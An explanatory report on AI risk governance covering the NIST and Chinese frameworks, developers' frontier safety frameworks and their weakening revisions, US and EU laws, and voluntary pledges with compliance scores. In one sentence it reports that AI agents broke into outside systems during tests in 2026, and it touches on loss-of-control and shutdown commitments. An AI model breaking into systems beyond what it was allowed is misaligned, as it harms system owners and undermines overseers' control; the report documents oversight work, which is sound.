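NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the usual cycle of identifying, assessing, treating and monitoring risks into four functions.

| Function | What the organisation does | Part of the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies and makes named people responsible | Supports every step |
| Map | Describes the system, its setting and the people it affects, and lists what could go wrong | Identify |
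| Measure | Tests the system and tracks each risk | Assess, monitor |
| Manage | Ranks the risks, acts on them and plans for incidents | Treat, monitor |

Suppose a hospital applies the NIST AI Risk Management Framework to a chatbot that tells patients how urgently they need care. Under Map, staff identify the worst error, which is sending an emergency patient home. Under Measure, they test the chatbot on past records and find that it misses, say, 12 of 400 emergencies (3%). Under Manage, they have a nurse check every answer and keep counting errors after launch. Under Govern, the hospital decides who can switch the chatbot off.

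Like ISO/IEC 42001, the framework sets no maximum error rate, so a hospital using it decides for itself whether a 3% error rate is tolerable. This lets hospitals, banks and software companies use the same framework.

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies and uses through "profiles". The main one covers generative AI, and *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural testing, dates it to July 2024. The profile lists 12 risks, including confident false statements and help with chemical or biological weapons, and suggests actions against each. In February 2026 NIST announced a programme of work on standards for AI agents, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an overview from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body.

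China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national cybersecurity standards committee, is also voluntary. Version 1.0, from September 2024, separates risks inherent in the technology, such as poisoned training data, from risks that arise in use, such as cyberattacks, and pairs them with countermeasures. Version 2.0, from September 2025, adds a third group for AI's wider effects on society. It also gives more attention to loss of control and introduces a way to grade risks by where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used.

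NIST lets each organisation identify its own risks, while the Chinese committee supplies a list. A list is easier to check against but goes out of date sooner, which may be one reason the committee released version 2.0 after only a year. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) group version 2.0 with the EU's code of practice as early attempts to turn technical safeguards into formal expectations. They caution that most such frameworks are too new for anyone to judge their effect.

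Monitoring is one of the weaker steps in practice. The World Internet Conference assessed the public arrangements of 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The sample doesn't represent the world, and countries could have arrangements they don't publish.

### From threshold to decision

A frontier safety framework applies the risk management cycle to a few catastrophic risks from a developer's most advanced models. It adds capability thresholds, which commit the developer to act if a model gains a specified dangerous ability.

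The table follows one threshold from the cybersecurity category of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework through the five steps. The structure comes from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the wording of the threshold comes from Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Step | What the developer does | OpenAI's "Critical" cyber threshold |
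|---|---|---|
| Risk domain | Chooses which harms to track | Cybersecurity, alongside biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement |
| Capability threshold | Describes the dangerous ability | With little or no human guidance, the model finds unknown flaws in secure systems or carries out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets |
| Evaluation | Tests whether a model has it | OpenAI's own tests, followed by outside evaluators |
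| Required safeguard | States what protection the ability calls for | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, during development as well as before release |
| Decision | Continues, pauses or releases | OpenAI decides, with an internal advisory group and a board committee to review and oversee |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025 the company moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies. Each tracked category has a lower threshold, "High", for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a higher one, "Critical", for models that could open up entirely new routes. Models that reach "High" need sufficient safeguards before deployment.

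In August 2026, OpenAI tested an upcoming model, Astra, and concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. According to Help Net Security, the company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and stronger protection of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work). It also planned to have government agencies and independent groups test the model before release. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as its first Critical-level model, as reported in *Path to Astra*, and began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

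So the threshold required OpenAI to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient, but did not forbid release. OpenAI also earns money from the release. Words such as "sophisticated" and "well-protected" leave further room for interpretation. But acting when tests cannot rule out a capability is stricter than waiting for proof that a model has it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already taken this precaution over biological weapons risks in 2025, Bengio and colleagues report.

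OpenAI may soon replace the framework behind this example. The April 2025 version was still OpenAI's latest in the collection that Zhu assembled at the Oxford Internet Institute (*Silent Revision*, 2026). But OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a more gradual decision process, in which a model now needs one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to reach the public. OpenAI had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

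### Twelve developers, 31 versions

The non-profit evaluator METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The figures below come from the dated list of documents in Zhu's collection. "Versions" includes each developer's first framework and every later one with a new label or date.

| Year | Developers publishing for the first time | Versions published | Developers with a framework at the end |
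|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2024 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 | 7 | 15 | 12 |
| 2026, to September | 0 | 10 | 12 |

Anthropic and OpenAI published risk management frameworks first, followed by Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic in 2024. Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere and Nvidia published theirs in 2025.

The number of companies with frameworks "more than doubled" in 2025, as Bengio and colleagues wrote that November, but all seven newcomers published theirs between 3 and 17 February, around the Paris AI summit. Most had promised a framework at the Seoul summit the year before. No other developer has published a first framework in the year and a half since February 2025.

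All the growth now comes from revisions to existing frameworks. Counting each framework once gives 12 instruments, while counting every version gives 31, nine of them Anthropic's. The 2026 entries include many new versions but no new frameworks.

The total also depends on what qualifies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early list with 11 companies, leaves out IBM, which had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices. A later copy of METR's list adds Nvidia as the twelfth. The World Internet Conference uses a broader scope, citing safety and security papers from Huawei, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Tencent. Most of these appear from their titles to be about protecting AI systems and the services built on them, so they would not count as frontier safety frameworks but would probably count as company instruments in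 AI-GED.

### Measured against older risk standards

Standards from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades are an obvious benchmark for AI companies' safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards, including those for medical devices. The Oxford-led team included staff of SaferAI, a non-profit that also rates the frameworks.

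The first gap they found is that developers tend not to define risk. The medical device standard defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. OpenAI refers to "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to some baseline, and other developers seem to mean the same thing without saying so. The two definitions can lead to different assessments. If a rival has already released a model that helps people write malware, a second model with the same ability adds little marginal risk, although the total danger may be high.

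Developers also rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did. Anthropic, one of the more open developers, says it loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Aviation regulators instead set a numerical limit of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Engineers can check a design against that figure, but nobody can check a model in the same way against a written scenario in which it gives "significant" help to an attacker.

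A capability threshold also measures risk only indirectly. A model might, for example, complete 80% of the steps in a simulated cyberattack. To estimate the risk from that result, the developer would have to estimate how many people would try such an attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks usually leave out this step. It is therefore unclear whether one company's top level for biology represents the same danger as its top level for AI research, let alone another company's top level.

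The standards also have weaknesses compared with the companies' frameworks. They are abstract and were not written for frontier AI, and ISO reviews its standards only every five years. Some developers run a quick test for early signs of danger and do a full evaluation only if they find any, which general risk standards rarely include. Several also provide for outside stress tests or incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, which seems sensible, although honestly estimating the probability of events that have never happened will be much harder than adding a definition of risk.

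SaferAI's ratings quantify similar criticisms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers all twelve developers and, according to Zhu, scores them against 65 criteria. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median, which is therefore about 18%. The assessment found commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what a company would do or check later whether it had done what it promised.

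These scores measure the documents rather than how safely a company behaves, so a careful developer with a short policy would score badly. Half of the ratings may also be out of date, because Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI have all published new versions in 2026.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents on managing AI risk, though many presumably overlap. It sorted them into four groups: governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. Deciding which mitigations a given threshold requires, and how well they have to work, is harder than listing them.

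### Weaker promises in later versions

Developers can revise their frameworks at any time. Zhu traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers and coded each as unchanged, stronger, weaker, removed, moved to another document or new. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or moved to another document.

That figure excludes 173 new commitments, a third of them in Meta's 2026 revision. If these are counted as changes, weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up 48% of the total. The revisions are therefore better described as a mix of loosened and new commitments than as a general retreat. Whether the additions make up for the losses depends on their content, which these counts don't measure.

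The table gives five of the changes.

| Developer and year | Earlier commitment | Later commitment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Continue to enable outside research and government access | Third-party evaluation at the company's discretion |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example | Threshold for AI that speeds up progress "substantially", with no figure |
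| Microsoft, 2026 | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | Discuss them at least every twelve months |
| Meta, 2026 | No outside release of a model at the "high" risk threshold | Release allowed if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| xAI, 2026 | Deploy only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK | General criteria for acceptable risk, with no figure |

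Some of these changes may be reasonable. xAI's old criterion allowed a model to be dishonest in 49% of cases, so removing it matters little. Meta's new rule resembles OpenAI's, and Meta announced the change openly.

Many other changes are hard to find. Zhu compared eight revisions with the changelog or announcement that the developer published for each. Developers did not clearly identify 64% of material changes, and did not mention 30% even by general topic. They failed to clearly identify weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The most transparent method is a redline, a copy of the text with every edit marked. Only Anthropic publishes redlines, and it has done so for five of its eight revisions.

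A weakness of the coding is that Anthropic's Claude models assisted with the first pass and did the reliability checks, and no second person coded the documents independently. The models agreed closely on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction, but less well on whether the developer had announced the change, so the 75% figure is probably more dependable than the 64%. Counting mixed changes as weakenings slightly inflates the 75% figure, which would be 70% without them.

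### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026, drew more criticism than any other revision. Zhu found that it weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and made 26 additions. Anthropic published no redline for three revisions, including this one.

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause training temporarily if its models advanced beyond its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Version 2.2, from May 2025, specified that if a model in training was at least as capable as one that required the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic would pause training until it had that standard in place.

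Version 3.0 makes the promise conditional on competitors' progress. Anthropic will delay development and release as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The obligation ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If Anthropic and a rival approached a dangerous capability in the same month, and neither had adequate security, the old wording would require Anthropic to stop until its security was ready, whatever the rival did. Under the new wording, Anthropic could continue because it would have no significant lead. If every leading developer adopted the same clause, none would have to stop in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest.

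Anthropic's main reason for revising its pledge to pause dangerous AI development is that a pause by one company might make the world less safe. According to the policy text in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also blamed the lack of agreement about federal regulation. Anthropic had hoped other companies would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or inform laws, but it says this has happened only in part.

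In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the old rule. But he argues that people had relied on the promise, and that abandoning it will make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. He writes that many outsiders now expect Anthropic's safety efforts to stop short of anything that would seriously interfere with its business. He also asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't.

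A lone pause probably would do little good if several rivals were close behind. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and its pledge to pause was valuable mainly because it was supposed to hold under commercial pressure. If a promise lapses when competitors catch up, they have little reason to slow down in return.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals and regular Risk Reports, with outside experts to review them. One of the goals, set in February, was to build an internal method by January 2027 for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards that would match all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this goal as complete on 6 October 2026. However, Anthropic set the goal and judged the outcome itself, and missing the goal would not have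 stopped any model from going ahead.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models. The aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was facing growing criticism from AI safety advocates at the time. The decision weakens the claim that Anthropic would never again put safety before a product launch. But a voluntary pause on releases falls short of its old promise to stop training, and outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the company's policy.

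Anthropic may add firmer rules. It plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### From company policy to legal duty

Legislators have started to build on the companies' own documents. This gives regulators something to enforce without having to write technical thresholds themselves.

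Developers can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with binding duties in the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must keep a safety and security framework. According to Zhu, they must assess it at least every twelve months, explain in a changelog how and why it has changed, and send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

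California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a risk management framework. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Before 2026, a company that skipped an evaluation it had promised risked mainly damage to its reputation. The state can now seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer fails to follow its own published framework.

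New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) cites the law by its bill number, S.6953-B. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a measure, SB 315, which *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) calls the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

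Requiring companies to keep their commitments also gives them a reason to commit to less. A developer takes on much more legal risk by writing "we will pause training" than by writing "we will consider appropriate measures". There is little evidence that companies are weakening their commitments for this reason. In Zhu's data, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them in revisions made before SB 53 took effect, compared with 72% in revisions made afterwards, but there are too few revisions in either period to show an effect.

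Microsoft's revision is a clearer case of a company weakening a commitment to match a legal minimum. It changed its review schedule from every six months to at least every twelve, explaining that it was aligning the schedule "with regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest interval the EU code allows.

Some developers now keep one document for the public and another for regulators. Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In version 3.0 of its main policy, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits into the compliance document without telling readers where they had gone. It has since removed the first three versions of that document from its website, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them. Outsiders must read both documents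 to learn what Anthropic has promised, and may have to work out which one a court would enforce.

Zhu also points out that neither the EU code nor SB 53 requires developers to list what they changed. A company can comply by explaining that it has made its safeguards "less prescriptive", and leave readers to find the twenty commitments affected. Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change, showing whether each one strengthens or weakens the company's commitments. Anthropic's redlines already come close to meeting such a rule, and the EU's AI Office, which receives every update, could compile the list itself.

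## Voluntary commitments and whether companies keep them

A frontier safety framework is a promise that one developer writes for itself. Companies have also made joint pledges, usually at a government's request, and political leaders have signed their own declarations. Companies have a mixed record of keeping their commitments. Of the first 16 companies to sign the Seoul commitments, ten had published their promised framework within a week of the deadline. A slightly different group of 16 made commitments to the White House, and there was public evidence that, on average, they had done about half of what they promised.

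### The main pledges since 2023

| Date | Pledge | Signatories | Main content | Deadline | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | 7 companies, rising to 16 by July 2024 | Testing, security, watermarking and public reporting | None | None, apart from the promise to report publicly |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code | The G7 issued it; companies follow it by choice | 11 commitments, including risk management and transparency | None | Companies' own reports to the OECD |
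| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 29 governments | Joint study of AI risks, and national policies to address them | None | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16 companies at first | A published framework for managing severe risks | Paris summit, February 2025 | Anyone can see whether a framework exists |
| December 2024 | Chinese AI Safety Commitments | Chinese developers, including DeepSeek | Similar to the Seoul commitments | Unclear | Unclear |
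| February 2026 | New Delhi commitments | Developers of advanced AI | Usage statistics and multilingual tests | Next AI summit, for the statistics | Anyone can see whether the statistics appear |
| 21 September 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, or "UN declaration" | 22 political leaders | Calls for mandatory testing, common standards and perhaps a new international institution | None | None |
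| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | 6 companies and the US president | Internal controls and an outside auditor | None reported | The auditor, whose findings can stay private |
| 9 November 2026 | Paris call | 6 states, 10 companies and 4 civil society groups | Independent testing, early warnings and ways to shut models down | None announced | A planned public directory of test results |

Most details of the 2023 and 2024 pledges come from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They point out that companies have not signed the G7 code the way they signed the White House commitments. The OECD has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025, but participation is voluntary and companies write their own answers. Less information is available on the Chinese commitments. METR links to an article from the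 Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, on how closely those commitments mirror the Seoul ones.

The table leaves out some narrower pledges, such as Canada's 2023 code for generative AI and the 2024 White House commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent. It also leaves out the declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries signed in Paris in February 2025, which is separate from the Paris call of November 2026.

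The September 2026 accord goes by two names, so a database could easily list it twice. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and the news site PYMNTS calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence".

### How many countries signed the UN declaration

Twenty countries and the European Commission backed the UN declaration at its launch. Reports differ on the number of backers because some count leaders and others count countries. EuroZprávy.cz's *Skupina 22 zemí přijala v OSN deklaraci o regulaci umělé inteligence* lists 22 countries, while Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists 22 political leaders.

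Leaders from 20 countries signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The list has 22 names because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The Finnish-language announcement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 22 leaders from 20 countries. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same number of countries, "Singapore, the European Union and 19 other countries", but wrongly describes Singapore as the only Asian signatory. Kazakhstan, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates also signed.

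The number of signatories may have risen since, because the text is open to other leaders. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were among the countries that had not signed at launch, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*.

"UN declaration" is a loose name, because the leaders issued the text on the sidelines of the General Assembly and the UN's members did not vote on it. It commits the signatories to little. They call on companies to accept mandatory testing before release, on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Under AI-GED's definitions, the text is closer to a recommendation than a voluntary commitment, since it mostly asks others to act.

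The sponsors also left the form of the institution open. EuroZprávy.cz reports that they had the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind as a model. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, preferred a body within the UN but wanted it to be flexible enough to keep powers that distrust the UN on board. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hoped to involve the G7 and G20, which can make decisions faster.

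### How the content changed

The early company pledges were mostly about testing models and managing severe risks. In 2023, companies told the White House they would test models for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, finding software flaws and replicating themselves. They also promised to protect their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The Seoul commitments of 2024 had the same focus.

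Under the New Delhi commitments, companies instead agreed to publish statistics on how people use AI, based on anonymised and aggregated data, to help governments plan for changes in work and education, according to Mint (2026). They also agreed to test their systems in several languages and cultural settings, because most existing tests favour English. Each company can choose which tests to use and which systems to examine. Both kinds of measurement are useful, and a chatbot that gives worse medical advice in Hindi than in English is a kind of safety problem. But neither commitment addresses dangerous capabilities, so they count as AI safety pledges only under a broad definition of safety.

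By September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, the emphasis was back on control. The White House accord has four parts, as the Cato Institute describes it:

1. The company sets up "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and how they behave.
2. It gives an internal team the authority to see that the controls work.
3. An outside auditor evaluates how the company has carried out the first two parts.
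4. An independent committee of the board oversees the team and reviews the auditor's reports.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the accord covers how a company manages its models, not how dangerous a model may be. The company also chooses the auditor and, according to PYMNTS, does not have to publish the results, so outsiders may never learn them. The accord does require someone to check the company's practices, whereas the Seoul commitments let outsiders read a company's policy but did not require anyone to check whether the company followed it.

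The Paris call is more specific about what companies owe outsiders. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings and shut systems down when things go wrong. They also agreed to disclose the capabilities, limitations and risks of their most advanced models. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the tests should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties.

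The 2023 commitments already included testing by independent experts before major releases and sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities. By 2026, the clearest additions were the outside auditor and the shutdown mechanisms.

The signatories also changed. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the companies behind the accord. A Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia as the Paris signatories. Only Anthropic and OpenAI are on both lists. Libnanews mentions seven participating companies in Paris, perhaps because not all the signatories joined the meeting. Ten is the better figure for signatories, since A Haber names all ten and cites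 the Canadian prime minister's office.

All six states behind the Paris call except France, which organised it, had also supported the UN declaration. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting, but neither country is among the six.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues carried out the most detailed study of whether companies kept a joint pledge. The pledge, a White House document, listed eight commitments but no criteria for keeping them, so the researchers broke it down into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the document's wording. For example, they split the commitment to let outsiders report flaws into two indicators: whether the company offers rewards for finding weaknesses in its AI, and whether its existing reward programme for software bugs covers its AI systems.

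The researchers scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, giving 480 scores in total. They used only material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, model documentation and safety policies, and excluded leaks and press reports. They searched by hand and with Perplexity, an AI search service. For indicators that concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship. Two of the researchers scored everything independently, and the whole team discussed the disagreements.

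The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). The paper calls this substantial agreement, but it works out to a Guilford's *g* of only about 0.51, compared with 0.83 for AGORA. The commitments were evidently hard to interpret even for people who had studied them closely.

| Company | Signed | Indicators met, of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
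| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
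| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

The average score is 53%. The paper's text lists Palantir and Scale AI at 37% each, but this report uses the higher scores from the paper's detailed tables because only those fit the published average.

The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other companies. The two comparisons largely overlap because the forum's six members are the first seven signatories minus Inflection. Inflection scored only 37% despite signing in the first round, so signing early probably matters less than being a large developer of advanced models with staff to write policies. Apple had only five months between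 signing and the end of the study period.

Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies at 0% | Companies at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing the origin of content | 92% | 1 | 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | 0 | 1 |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 | 1 |
| Information sharing | 53% | 0 | 2 |
| Testing by internal and external "red teams" | 35% | 6 | 2 |
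| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 | 0 |
| Reporting of flaws by third parties | 34% | 8 | 3 |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 10 | 1 |

The top score for watermarking is inflated. Half the companies did not make models that produce audio or images, so they had nothing to watermark, but they still received full marks. Excluding those companies' watermarking scores lowers the overall average from 53% to 50%.

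The lowest score, for the security of model weights, is also uncertain. It is 17% in the paper's abstract, with 11 companies at zero, and 23% in the results section, though it ranks last either way. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the detailed tables but is listed in the text among the companies with zero.

Companies' results varied widely by indicator. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. All 16 also got the point for joining a safety forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI.

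### What the scores can and cannot measure

The study can credit only what companies disclose. A company with excellent security for its model weights may have good reasons not to describe it, and would score the same as a company with no security. Some companies may also be unable to publish information they have shared with a government. The 53% average is therefore the share of indicators that companies met publicly, and some may have done more in private.

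The scores can also be too high, because the researchers accepted companies' published accounts and could not inspect their practices. Where the wording was vague, they applied a lenient standard and gave credit for constructive steps even if a company's other conduct conflicted with those steps. Meta, for instance, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

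The disclosure problem affects the public reporting commitment least, because companies had promised to publish this information. A company that had not published its safety evaluations had broken that part of the promise, whatever it did internally. The companies met the reporting indicators in 72 of 112 cases, or 64%, and this is probably the study's best single estimate of compliance. Even OpenAI, the top scorer overall, missed the indicators on reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses.

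A high score is evidence that a company's conduct matches the commitment, but the company might have behaved the same way without it. The study has no scores from before July 2023, and several of the high scorers were already testing their models and publishing documentation by then.

It was also unclear whether every company had committed to everything it was scored on. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any released at the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, while the September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model at the time. A company that mainly built products on other developers' models could sign without having much to test or protect.

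An earlier check reached similar conclusions with a different method. Wang and colleagues recount that a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories a year after the pledge what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, and less on information sharing and reporting. Companies' own claims can be optimistic. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted that as public reporting. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme without saying whether it covered AI.

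### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments had a much clearer test because each company promised to publish a framework by the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. The original 16 signatories fall into four groups, based on METR's list and the dates in Zhu's collection.

| Result | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework published before 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Naver, OpenAI |
| Framework published between 3 and 17 February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI |
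| Something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | Inflection, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Ten of the 16 (63%) had therefore published a framework by 17 February, although one or more of them may have published theirs a few days after the summit. METR's list adds four developers to the original 16. Magic and Nvidia have frameworks, while the Chinese companies 01.AI and Minimax did not have one when METR compiled the list. That brings the total to 12 of 20 (60%).

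The cluster of frameworks published in February is good evidence that the deadline worked. It is weaker evidence that pledges work in general, because Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before anyone signed in Seoul, and publishing a framework is much easier than following it.

The deadline seems to have had no effect once it passed, since Zhu's collection has no later framework from the six companies in the last two rows. In November 2026 one of them, Mistral, signed the Paris call, which includes another promise about managing risks. Neither the summit organisers nor the other signatories could penalise the six companies in the meantime.

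### How a pledge can gain legal force

Under consumer protection law, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. The Cato Institute notes that a public commitment could give the FTC grounds to act if the company breaks it. For example, if a developer advertised that an outside auditor checks its controls every year but had never hired one, the FTC could argue that the claim misled customers. It would have a harder case against a developer whose controls exist but are poor, because someone would first have to decide what "robust" means, and the accord names no agency or document for that. Evidence would also be harder to find if audit results were private.

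A government department that buys AI can write the terms of a pledge into its contract. If the supplier then skips a promised test, the department can cancel the contract or claim damages. None of the nine pledges in the table is a procurement rule, so each department would have to add the terms to its own contracts. The terms would bind only companies that sell to the government.

**Auditors and courts.** Auditors can't fine companies, but their reports create a record. The Cato Institute argues that if something goes wrong, this record could help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. Courts might also come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, which would affect companies that never signed it, but that would take years of litigation. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can also look for a lenient one.

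Of the voluntary commitments, those made in Seoul have gone furthest toward becoming law. California's SB 53 turned the promise to publish a framework into a legal duty for large developers. The 2023 White House commitments also allowed for later regulation, since the companies said they would follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force.

The Cato Institute also has the opposite worry, that the accord gives the government too much discretion. The accord sets out the companies' duties but not which sanctions the government may use, whether a clean audit protects a company from legal action, or whether officials could respond with export controls. A company might therefore keep a voluntary pledge because it fears a penalty that isn't in any law.

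### The case for and against pledges

The main argument for pledges is that they are faster than laws. The White House obtained its first commitments in July 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, while the EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Wang and colleagues add that pledges let companies try different methods before governments write one into law, and can apply across countries with different legal systems. The Seoul commitments support this argument well, since they brought frameworks from companies in the United States, Canada, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates before those countries could have agreed on a common law.

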